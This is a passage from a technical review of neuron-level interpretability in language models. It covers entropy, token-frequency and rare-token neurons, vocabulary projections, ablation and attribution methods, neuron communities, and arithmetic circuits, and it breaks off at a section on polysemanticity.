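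The division between prediction and suppression doesn't carry over directly to gated models, where the same neuron can promote a set of tokens on one input and suppress it on another. The sign of the neuron's output vector is arbitrary, so the skew of its projection has no fixed meaning.

A few neurons act mainly on attention, a role that a list of the tokens they promote would not reveal. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the vector this token contributes is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to the first token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. To find neurons that control how much a head attends to the first token, Gurnee and colleagues computed how much each neuron's output vector would raise the head's score for that token. They then removed the highest-scoring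 layer-4 neuron's contribution from the input of one head in layer 5. When the neuron's activation had been positive, the removal made the head attend less to the first token and add a longer vector to the residual stream.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had some of the largest weights in the model, even though training penalises large weights. This seemed to make no sense, because the neuron's projection onto the vocabulary varied less from token to token than any other neuron's, so it changed every token's score by nearly the same amount.

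Gurnee and colleagues proposed that a neuron writing in a direction the unembedding ignores affects the output through the final normalisation. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream in such a direction. If this doubles the number by which normalisation divides the stream, the logits fall to 2, 1 and 0.

| | Logits | Probabilities |
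|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 4, 2, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% |
| With the neuron | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |

Some neurons make the model less confident without changing how it ranks the possible next tokens. They are called entropy neurons because they raise the output's entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

When researchers fixed the neuron's activation at higher and higher values, the divisor grew, the ranking of the correct token barely moved, and entropy rose. A neuron one layer earlier, whose output vector points in almost the opposite direction, lowered entropy. But the researchers set these activation values themselves, and in some cases a higher activation reduced entropy.

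Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, separated a last-layer neuron's direct effect on the logits from its effect through the divisor in the final LayerNorm. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the test with the divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect.

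They also found directions in the stream that have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular input directions and gives the strength with which the matrix responds to each. GPT-2 small's unembedding has 768 such directions, and the strength drops almost to zero for about the last dozen. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along these, which lets them lengthen the stream without favouring particular tokens. This gives the model a use for directions that would otherwise seem wasted, since it has only 768 dimensions for scoring 50,257 tokens.

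Stolfo and colleagues found the same kind of neuron in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2, replacing these neurons' activations with their average values changed the entropy of the predictions but rarely changed which token the model ranked as most likely.

Lowering the model's confidence reduces its loss when its prediction is wrong and increases the loss when the prediction is right. For example, when a passage begins to repeat, attention heads detect the repetition and push the model to continue it word for word. Entropy neurons then reduce the model's confidence, which limits the loss if the second passage differs from the first.

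### Neurons that follow token frequency

When the context gives few clues about the next token, a sensible guess is to assign each token a probability equal to its frequency in text generally. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the output towards or away from this guess by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency.

Suppose "the" is 10,000 times as common as "zebra", and a neuron adds 0.1 times the logarithm of each token's frequency to its logit. The logit of "the" rises by 0.1 × ln(10,000), or 0.92, relative to that of "zebra", so the odds of "the" against "zebra" rise by a factor of 2.5. If the neuron subtracted the same amounts instead, the odds would shift towards the rarer word by the same factor.

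The clearest measurements come from Pythia 410M. Its less confident predictions were closer to the overall token frequencies, as expected if the model falls back on frequency when unsure. Replacing a token-frequency neuron's activation with its average changed the distance between the predictions and those frequencies, and much of the change came from the single direction that corresponds to token frequency.

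Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons change individual logits. But they change all of them a little, according to a property that no short list of tokens shows. Someone who saw only the top of the list might say such a neuron promotes common words and miss its graded effect on the whole vocabulary.

### Neurons with a large effect on rare tokens

In *Emergent Specialization* (May 2025), Liu and colleagues used the same averaging procedure to look for last-layer neurons that matter for rare tokens. They ranked the neurons by the average absolute change in loss on those tokens. In Pythia-410M, the top 1.7% had more influence than the trend among lower-ranked neurons would predict, while 87.4% had almost none. The top group includes neurons that boost rare tokens and neurons that suppress them. It was absent at the start of training and became more distinct as training went on.

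A follow-up in September, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), found a similar top group of about 1% of neurons in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. Ranking neurons by their effect on common tokens showed no such group. The two papers define "rare" differently. The earlier paper used correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary, while *Distributed Specialization* used tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency, excluding the very rarest because they behaved erratically.

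There is fairly good evidence that some neurons have an unusually large influence on rare tokens, but it is less clear that they specialize in rare tokens. A neuron that shifts the whole output towards common words, or makes the model less confident, would also have a large effect on rare tokens. Neither ranking distinguishes between these possibilities, so some rare-token neurons may actually be token-frequency or entropy neurons.

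Liu and colleagues also conclude that the rare-token neurons work together without forming separate clusters. These neurons' activations are a little less independent than those of random neurons. Capturing 95% of the variation in a group of rare-token neurons takes 72% to 81% as many dimensions as there are neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for random groups.

The claim about clusters is weaker. Since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, "clustered" can only mean that some neurons have closely related activations. On a standard measure of this, the rare-token neurons scored higher than random neurons in all five models (0.27 to 0.39 against 0.15 to 0.19). The difference was statistically significant in only one model, which the paper treats as evidence that the neurons are distributed. But five differences in the same direction, some of them twofold, look more like modest clustering that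 the tests were too weak to confirm.

They found no sign of attention heads dedicated to rare tokens. Removing a head chosen for its influence changed the rare-token neurons' activations about as much as removing a random one. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced the activations by 45% to 50%.

### Splitting a weight vector into parts

A projection is easy to read when a few related tokens stand out. Often they don't, perhaps because the vector is a sum of several readable parts. Avrahamy and colleagues use a method called ROTATE to try to recover these parts from the weights alone.

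The method relies on kurtosis. In earlier work on Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, other researchers had identified neurons that strongly promote a single concept. When Avrahamy and colleagues projected these onto the vocabulary, the median one had higher kurtosis than about 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. So they search for directions close to a neuron's weight vector w that have high kurtosis. For each candidate direction v, they compute

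1 − cos(v, w) − λ log(1 + K)

where K is the kurtosis of the scores vW_U and λ sets the balance between the two aims. They adjust v to make this number as small as possible. The log term rewards directions that affect a few tokens strongly, and the cosine term penalises directions far from w. The cosine term is essential. A rotation, or the reflection that the method actually uses, can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so without this term the search could end at a readable direction that has nothing to do with the neuron.

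After each search, the method hides the tokens that stood out so that the next search finds a new direction. Fifty searches give up to 50 directions, called vocabulary channels. Together they reconstruct the original vector's direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

Avrahamy and colleagues applied ROTATE to the gate vectors of 100 random neurons in each of four layers to check whether the channels describe real behaviour. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron's activations were significantly higher on the fitting texts. For comparison, they used the sparse autoencoder features closest to each gate vector.

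| Model and layer | Channels that passed | Best autoencoder method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

ROTATE outperforms the autoencoders in every comparison, although they were trained to describe the residual stream, not to decompose weight vectors. Even so, more than half of the channels in Gemma failed.

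Output vectors need a different test, because a neuron writes all the parts of its output vector at once. The researchers fed the vector into the model after a prompt made of repeated words, which leads the model to put the vector into words. When they removed one channel from the vector and repeated the test, the share of generated tokens that belonged to that channel fell by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel instead raised that share by 14% to 24% on average, but the effect varied greatly between cases. The channels are therefore separable parts of the vector. The test doesn't measure how much each part matters when the neuron fires on ordinary text, since the model never receives an output vector on its own in normal use.

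ROTATE also improved descriptions of what makes neurons fire. For 150 Llama neurons, the researchers combined channels from both input vectors into a description, and a language model judged whether it explained an activation better than the description by Choi and colleagues. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the ROTATE descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. They roughly tied with a simpler method, which combined the texts that activate a neuron most strongly with the vocabulary projection, on the top 100 texts and did better on lower-ranked ones. We would expect this if descriptions based on the top texts fit only the strongest activations.

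The method is designed to find parts that show up as small groups of tokens, so it would be of little use for an entropy neuron, whose effect isn't specific to particular tokens.

### The J-lens, which includes the later layers

The plain projection treats an early neuron as if the layers above it did nothing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It starts with a small change to the stream at some layer and token. The change passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, can also reach later tokens. The J-lens averages the resulting changes in the final stream over many positions. For each layer ℓ, this gives a d × d matrix J_ℓ, and the readout of a vector v becomes

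v J_ℓ W_U

If the later layers ignored v, J_ℓ would leave it unchanged and the readout would be the plain projection. Neuron B from the toy layer has output vector (1, 0, 0), and its plain projection gives 1 for both "puppy" and "the", and 0 for "dog" and "tax". If the later layers add, on average, one unit along the third coordinate for each unit along the first, J_ℓ turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 1), and the scores become 2 for "puppy", 1.4 for "the", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "tax". The component added by the later layers makes the neuron look like one that promotes words for dogs.

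The J-lens describes an average response to small changes. A neuron's actual effect in a particular sentence may differ, especially if the neuron adds a large vector or if later layers respond to it only in certain contexts. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, very noisy values from some positions can also corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the stream's vectors into clusters, computes a matrix for each and mostly discards the clusters that give bad readouts.

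### Reading neurons by what they add

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to argue for a return to neurons. Their best example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B that fires both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to say who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases.

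Choi and colleagues' system wrote a description of this neuron based on the texts that activate it, and that description doesn't mention "John". The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. The vector itself would lower "John", among other tokens, so the neuron raises it.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That is surprisingly low given how often researchers describe neurons as having several meanings, but it is a share of the cases in which a neuron adds something, not of neurons. A gated neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without ever adding both at once. The result also depends on what counts as unrelated, and on the J-lens showing everything important in the vector.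 For example, a readout made of tokens can't show a change in confidence.

It is also hard to reconcile with ROTATE, which splits a single output vector into dozens of channels that the neuron writes together. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. ROTATE runs a fixed number of searches, so the number of channels isn't a count of concepts, and many channels could be weak or closely related. If so, one concept could dominate the readout while the rest of the vector held many weak ones. Comparing the two directly on the same neurons would settle this.

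Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Neurons in different layers would be hard to compare if each layer represented concepts differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that a layer is free to store a concept along its own direction, but the finding suggests that most layers don't do this much. That makes sense, since the stream carries a neuron's output forward unchanged and any later layer may need to read it. The strength of the output's effect may change even where its meaning doesn't, because the same vector counts for less once the stream's norm has grown.

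Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which earlier researchers saw as a reason to doubt that neurons are a useful unit. Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are spread across many neurons, but report that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone tracing an answer could therefore follow it through many small, interpretable contributions. However, "related to" is a loose standard, and a list of related concepts doesn't explain how the model combines them to reach one answer rather than another. The finding also doesn't help much with editing facts, since there is still no single neuron to change.

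## Testing neurons by switching them off, alone and in groups

A neuron can fire on French text without helping the model predict French. Its output vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses, or a later neuron may cancel what it adds. The neuron may also respond to the same inputs as other neurons that do help the model predict French. Recorded activations can look the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, researchers change a neuron's activation while the model runs and measure what happens to the output.

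### Three ways to change an activation

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, which removes its whole contribution to the residual stream. But zero may be an abnormal value for that neuron. Suppose its activation always lies between 3.9 and 4.1. Later layers have only ever received a stream that contains about four times the neuron's output vector, which acts as a constant, much like a bias. Setting the activation to zero removes this constant and may severely damage the model's performance, even if the small variation around 4 carries no information. Similarly, zeroing the massive values in Llama 2 7B ruined the model's performance, but fixing them at their averages did no harm.

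Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a collection of texts. This keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only the variation, but the result depends on the collection. If every text is an addition problem, a neuron that detects arithmetic has nearly the same activation on all of them, so replacing it with its average changes almost nothing and the neuron looks useless. The average can also be a value the neuron rarely takes. For example, a gated neuron with an activation of 5 on half of the texts and −5 on the other half has an average of zero.

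Steering multiplies a neuron's activation by a chosen number α, or adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream. Multiplying by α = 0 is the same as zero ablation, α = 1 changes nothing, and larger or negative values show what happens when the neuron contributes more than usual or in the opposite direction. Strong steering takes the model far outside its normal range. In an extreme case, *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about Qwen3-8B, steered each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked the model who it was. The added vector was up to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. Adding such a large vector shows what its direction can do to the model, but little about what the neuron does at its normal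 strength.

Doubling a neuron's activation does not necessarily double its effect. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) report substantial nonlinear effects that differ from neuron to neuron. A steering result at one strength is therefore a poor predictor of the result at another.

Researchers can also apply all three interventions to many neurons at once, or to only some of the neurons' activations. For example, Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations throughout a model.

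### Estimating thousands of ablations at once

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so ablating them one at a time takes 458,752 runs for a single text. Gradients give an estimate for all of them from one run forwards and one backwards. For a measured output m, such as the logit of the correct token, the usual score is

attribution = activation × ∂m/∂activation

The gradient measures how much m changes for a small change in the activation, and multiplying by the activation extends that to a change all the way to zero. The estimate is exact if m changes linearly with the activation, but can be very wrong otherwise.

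Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a neuron raises the correct token's logit lead over the other by 8, from −2 to 6. With the neuron active, the correct token has a probability of 99.75%. Ablating the neuron lowers this to 12%, a drop of 2.12 in log-probability. Attribution estimates the drop by multiplying the neuron's contribution to the lead by the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the lead. That gradient is only 0.0025, because the log-probability is almost flat near certainty, so the estimate is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about a hundred times too small. Measuring the difference between the two logits instead of the log-probability avoids this problem, since ablation and attribution then both give an effect of 8.

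Integrated gradients, an older remedy, averages the gradient at several points between two values of the activation. With enough points, it would recover the 2.12 in this example. But it needs a backward pass for each point and tends to be noisy in deep networks.

RelP takes a different approach. It leaves the forward run alone but treats each nonlinear step as if it were linear when computing gradients. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time as another group and were the first to apply it to individual neurons, use these rules for Llama:

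| Step | What RelP holds fixed in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm | The number that divides the stream |
| SiLU(z) = z × σ(z) | The factor σ(z) |
| Attention | The weights given to each position |
| Gate times up reading | Nothing, but it halves the gradient |

Golden's locally linear maps rely on the same kind of freezing. The attributions are halved because they would otherwise count the activation twice. The gated neuron from the earlier example has a gate reading of 2, an up reading of −1.5 and an activation of −2.64. With σ fixed at 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × (−1.5). Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives −2.64 for each, which adds up to twice the activation. Halving both makes them add up to the activation itself, so the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer.

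RelP needs only one backward pass, but its results are estimates, so researchers still have to check the neurons it selects by ablating them in the unmodified model.

### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

Arora and colleagues used these tools to find how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Each test item is a pair of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent" and "The parents". They measured the difference between the logits of the matching and mismatched verbs. The items follow four sentence patterns, and the harder ones put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the model should prefer "does" to "do".

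For each pattern, they ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs, kept the top k and set all the others to their averages on 40 new pairs. Two numbers describe the outcome. With m(M) for the intact model's average logit difference, m(∅) for the difference with every neuron at its average, and m(C) for the difference with only the chosen neurons active,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

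If these differences were 5, 1 and 4.8, faithfulness would be 3.8/4, or 0.95. Completeness, which should be close to 0, uses the same formula but ablates the chosen neurons and leaves the others active. If a set has high faithfulness but its completeness is well above 0, the set can perform the task, but so can the neurons left out of it.

With integrated gradients, the sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than those from the layer's output, but still somewhat larger than the sets of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, the neuron and feature sets were about the same size, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The autoencoders came from a public collection for Llama, and each had eight times as many features as the residual stream has coordinates. Tests on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters supported the same conclusion.

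This weakens a common argument for preferring autoencoders, that computation is spread across too many neurons for circuit work. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. An autoencoder reproduces a model's activations only approximately, so an autoencoder circuit may have to include the error as an extra part that nobody can interpret.

The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and the attention layers work normally throughout. The new pairs also follow the same patterns as the ones used for ranking. So about 200 units are enough to carry the subject's number through the feedforward layers in short, regular sentences, but English agreement in general may need many more.

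Two hundred neurons are also a lot to examine, and circuits have far more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They list the size of these circuits as a limitation.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Their second case has more steps. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had found features for these steps in another model by training a replacement for its feedforward layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

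RelP picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, the researchers chose by hand 23 neurons whose automatic descriptions, written by Choi and colleagues' system, seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

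Selecting neurons because their descriptions fit a hypothesis, and then choosing a steering strength for each group, makes the hypothesis easier to confirm. The specific changes in the answer are harder to attribute to these choices. If the "Texas" neurons mattered only in a general way, suppressing them should have made the answer worse, but there would be no reason for it to become the capital of a different state.

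One neuron in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, was tested on all 50 questions in the set. Scaling its activation by factors between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. So a single neuron sometimes has a large and specific effect, even in a computation that involves hundreds of neurons.

### Searching for groups without choosing a task first

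Both experiments start from a task that a person thought of. Testing every group of neurons instead is impractical, since Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups. Shilov, Fel and colleagues narrowed the search by looking for neurons that repeatedly matter on the same texts (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026).

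They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of educational web text, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and computed each neuron's attribution to the log-probability of the model's top prediction at the last token. Log-probability flattens out near certainty, but this does little harm here because they only needed to rank neurons within a text. For each text, they kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then linked two neurons if they appeared in these lists together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into tightly linked groups, which they called communities. They kept communities with at most 128 neurons. They handled 17 neurons separately because each was among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of texts.

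So far, the groups reflect only correlations between attributions. To test them, Shilov and colleagues ran the model on another ten million texts and measured how far each intervention moved its prediction. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means it fell to about 82%.

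| Test | Neurons set to zero | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All neurons in the tested layers | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All neurons in the tested layers except the group | At most 0.2 |

The last two tests do not switch off the neurons that are nearly always important. Without the test of layer necessity, a group could count as sufficient just because its layers didn't matter for that text.

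Thousands of groups passed on some texts. Here are four, with the model's top prediction and its probability.

| Text | Group size | Intact model | Without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diagnostic services play an" | 6 | essential (75%) | crucial (33%) |
| "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | 9 | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| "Finally, some NGOs" | 9 | are (13%) | leaders (53%) |
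| "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x" | 42 | 47 (100%) | 43 (51%) |

On 10.3% of the new texts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7% when a single group had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. Groups of 16 neurons or fewer were enough for 6.7%. The paper uses the word "explain" for these cases, meaning that the group accounts only for what certain layers contribute to the prediction.

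The procedure gives a group many chances to pass, because it tries different subsets of the group's layers and pools the groups from six ways of dividing the network. Its results therefore need a baseline. In a smaller run with one million texts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between successful groups, keeping each group's size and layers. The shuffled groups covered 2.9% of texts, compared with 9.9% for the originals. This baseline is demanding because every shuffled neuron came from a group that had passed on at least one text.

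The same run also tested groups made up of the neurons with the largest activations, chosen without using gradients. These groups covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of texts, slightly less than the shuffled groups, so how strongly a neuron fires is evidently a poor guide to whether the model is using it.

Most of the groups do simple things. An OpenAI model sorted a large sample by function, and 42.3% completed common phrases such as "each other", while another 19.5% suppressed a particular word. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the texts covered, because a group that handles a rule of grammar is useful in many sentences. Retrieval and computation together made up 3.7% of the groups. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

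They also acknowledge that the search can miss groups. It looks only at the last token, so it cannot find a group in which some neurons read a number at one position and others use it at another. Each division of the network puts a neuron in just one group, though a neuron may take part in several computations. The results depend on the texts used to build the network, and common behaviours are easier to find. The remaining 90% of texts may depend on small groups that the method missed, or on computations spread over too many neurons to form a small group, and the 10.3% figure doesn't show which.

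### Six neurons that prepare for a vowel

The group in the first row of the table makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It has six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These six come from a larger group that passed all three tests on 20,339 texts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an".

The group might still work on only some uses of "an", so Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 texts ending in the article without checking whether the group had passed on them. Setting the six neurons to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99, a drastic change, while zeroing six random neurons did almost nothing. When they instead kept the six and four of the nearly always important neurons, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. The model didn't need the group for a few texts, mostly stock phrases such as "to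 give you an", where it can presumably predict "example" from the phrase itself.

To test what happens when only some of the six neurons are missing, the researchers tried all 64 on/off combinations on 100 texts where the group had passed. They had already switched off the other feedforward neurons in the six layers.

| Members still active | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
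| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 removes most of the damage by itself, more than any other neuron in the group, but ablating it alone has little effect because the other five compensate. Someone who ablated the model's neurons one at a time would therefore conclude that none of the six has much to do with "an".

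Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. It can arise simply because probabilities flatten near certainty. Suppose a vowel word trails by 2 in the logits without the contributions of two neurons, each of which adds 5. The word leads by 8 with both neurons active and by 3 with only one. Removing either neuron lowers the log-probability by only 0.05, since the model still gives the word a 95% probability. Removing both lowers it by 2.13, more than 20 times the sum of the separate losses. Later neurons could also compensate by activating more strongly when an earlier contribution is missing, and the table doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

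Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough, and Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Backups of this kind would produce both findings, but so would a computation in which every neuron supplies a different small piece. Researchers have to test combinations of neurons to find out which is the case.

Some groups have no backups. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A large effect from ablating one neuron is therefore good evidence that the model uses it on those texts, as long as zero is a normal value for that neuron. A small effect is weak evidence either way, because backups may compensate for the missing neuron.

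### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

Arithmetic suits these tests because the answers are unambiguous and the supply of problems is endless. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple property of the problem. Some respond when a number or the result falls in a certain range, others to its remainder after division, to a pattern in its digits, or to two equal operands. One neuron in layer 30 promotes "5", "05" and "005", and they class this behavior as both a digit pattern and a range from 4 to 6.

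A few of these rules together can give an answer, though none can alone. For 34 + 25, one neuron might promote every number from 50 to 60 and another every number that ends in 9. The only number both promote is 59. Ablating either neuron would leave the other's effect in place, so the model might be wrong by ten or by one instead of failing completely.

The original evidence came mostly from problems written in symbols. Naganna and colleagues tested whether three Llama 3 models, with one to eight billion parameters, also use the same neurons for word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the second half of the network by attribution and kept the top 2,000 per layer. They then re-ranked those with exact interventions, replacing one neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measuring the effect on the answer's probability.

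The formats shared the largest proportion of neurons when the lists contained about 50 to 100 per layer. In the eight-billion-parameter model, keeping only about 100 to 500 shared neurons in each of those layers preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Ablating the shared neurons did far more damage than ablating the same number of random ones. These interventions left the attention layers and the first half of the network intact, so the results apply only to the last part of the calculation.

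Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because it uses a different circuit for the other format.

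The copying experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The copied activations come from late layers in a run that had already reached the right answer, so some of them probably encode the answer itself. Copying those would fix the output no matter what had gone wrong earlier, even if the right numbers had never reached the last token. The experiment does show that the model can use these activations in either format, which it couldn't do if each format had its own incompatible code.

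The neurons' roles were less consistent across formats. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons, and 20.1% of the shared multiplication neurons, fell into exactly the same set of heuristic families in all three formats. Exact agreement is a strict test because a neuron can belong to several families. On average, the sets for any two formats overlapped by 75%.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced a smaller mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, starting from questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, with December next to January, so one might guess that it finds the answer by moving six steps around the circle.

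The model doesn't use the circle to combine the month and the number. The circle is present at the word "August", but at the last token, where the model has to answer, a reliable circle appears only in layers 22 to 25. By then the model has already combined the month and the number, in the feedforward layer of layer 18. A structure can therefore be easy to find in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it for the obvious purpose.

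To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues learned a few directions in the residual stream that could be used to copy one piece of information, such as the month, from one question to another. Just before layer 18's feedforward layer, copying the coordinates along these directions replaced the month or the number of months in more than 95% of cases. Just after it, the success rate for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, while copying the answer began to work almost perfectly.

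The layer computes an ordinary sum. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the stream from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied it from the question about August into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of the copies in this direction gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model name a month. The model had often found the right sum even when it gave the wrong month, so those errors must come from turning the sum back into a month.

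The model stores the sum as a set of waves. For a period T, it represents a number n by the pair

sin(2πn/T), cos(2πn/T)

which repeats every T steps. With T = 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same pair, so the pair gives the last digit. With T = 2 it says only whether the number is even. Longer periods separate 14 from 24. The periods that Feucht and colleagues could recover reliably were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all natural for decimal numbers. They found no role for a period of 12 in the sums for months, or of 7 in those for days of the week.

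Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, write along these waves, and the same neurons are used for addition, months, days and hours. They form a separate cluster for each period, and each neuron's activation rises and falls with the period it writes. Feucht and colleagues chose them because their output vectors aligned with the directions that carry the answer, so the evidence comes more from weights than from ablation. Shilov and colleagues partly checked this selection by ranking the layer's neurons by attribution, and the top 40 included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 relevant ones for days of the week. They also found a group of eight addition neurons in layers 18 and 19 that passed the ablation tests on a range of problems.

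The wave and rule-of-thumb explanations overlap. A neuron whose activation peaks whenever the sum ends in 4 follows a wave with a period of ten, and Nikankin and colleagues' method could also classify it as detecting a remainder. The explanations differ more in how organized the computation is. Feucht and colleagues describe a compact adder that several tasks share, while a bag of heuristics need not have any overall organization. Layer 18 may contain the adder, and later layers may contain the looser rules that turn its result into a token, but nobody has yet traced the path between them.

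### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

For some purposes, whether a neuron is useful matters more than how it fits into a computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in models with public weights as ready-made tools for safety work. The usual tools need training. A classifier for harmful text learns from labelled examples. A steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, usually comes from examples or from a sparse autoencoder.

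Every neuron's activation can serve as a detector, and its output vector as a steering vector. The difficulty is finding the right neuron among hundreds of thousands. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and the tokens that the J-lens associates with their output vectors.

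The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods. This difference makes sense because a detector has to recognise all forms of harmful text, and one neuron may fire on only some of them, or on harmless text too. Steering only requires pushing the model in a suitable direction, which the vector does whether or not the neuron would have fired.

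Someone with good labelled examples should therefore still train a classifier. Using a neuron is more attractive when there are no examples, or when a new concern comes up and there is no time to collect them.

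## Whether a single neuron has a single role

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. For example, one in the smallest Pythia model fires on "prime factors" and many unrelated phrases.

Researchers observe polysemanticity when they look at what a neuron fires on. Superposition is one explanation for it, and is a claim about how the network stores information. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network representing more sparse features (features that most inputs lack) than it has neurons, by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions.

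### Three features in two neurons

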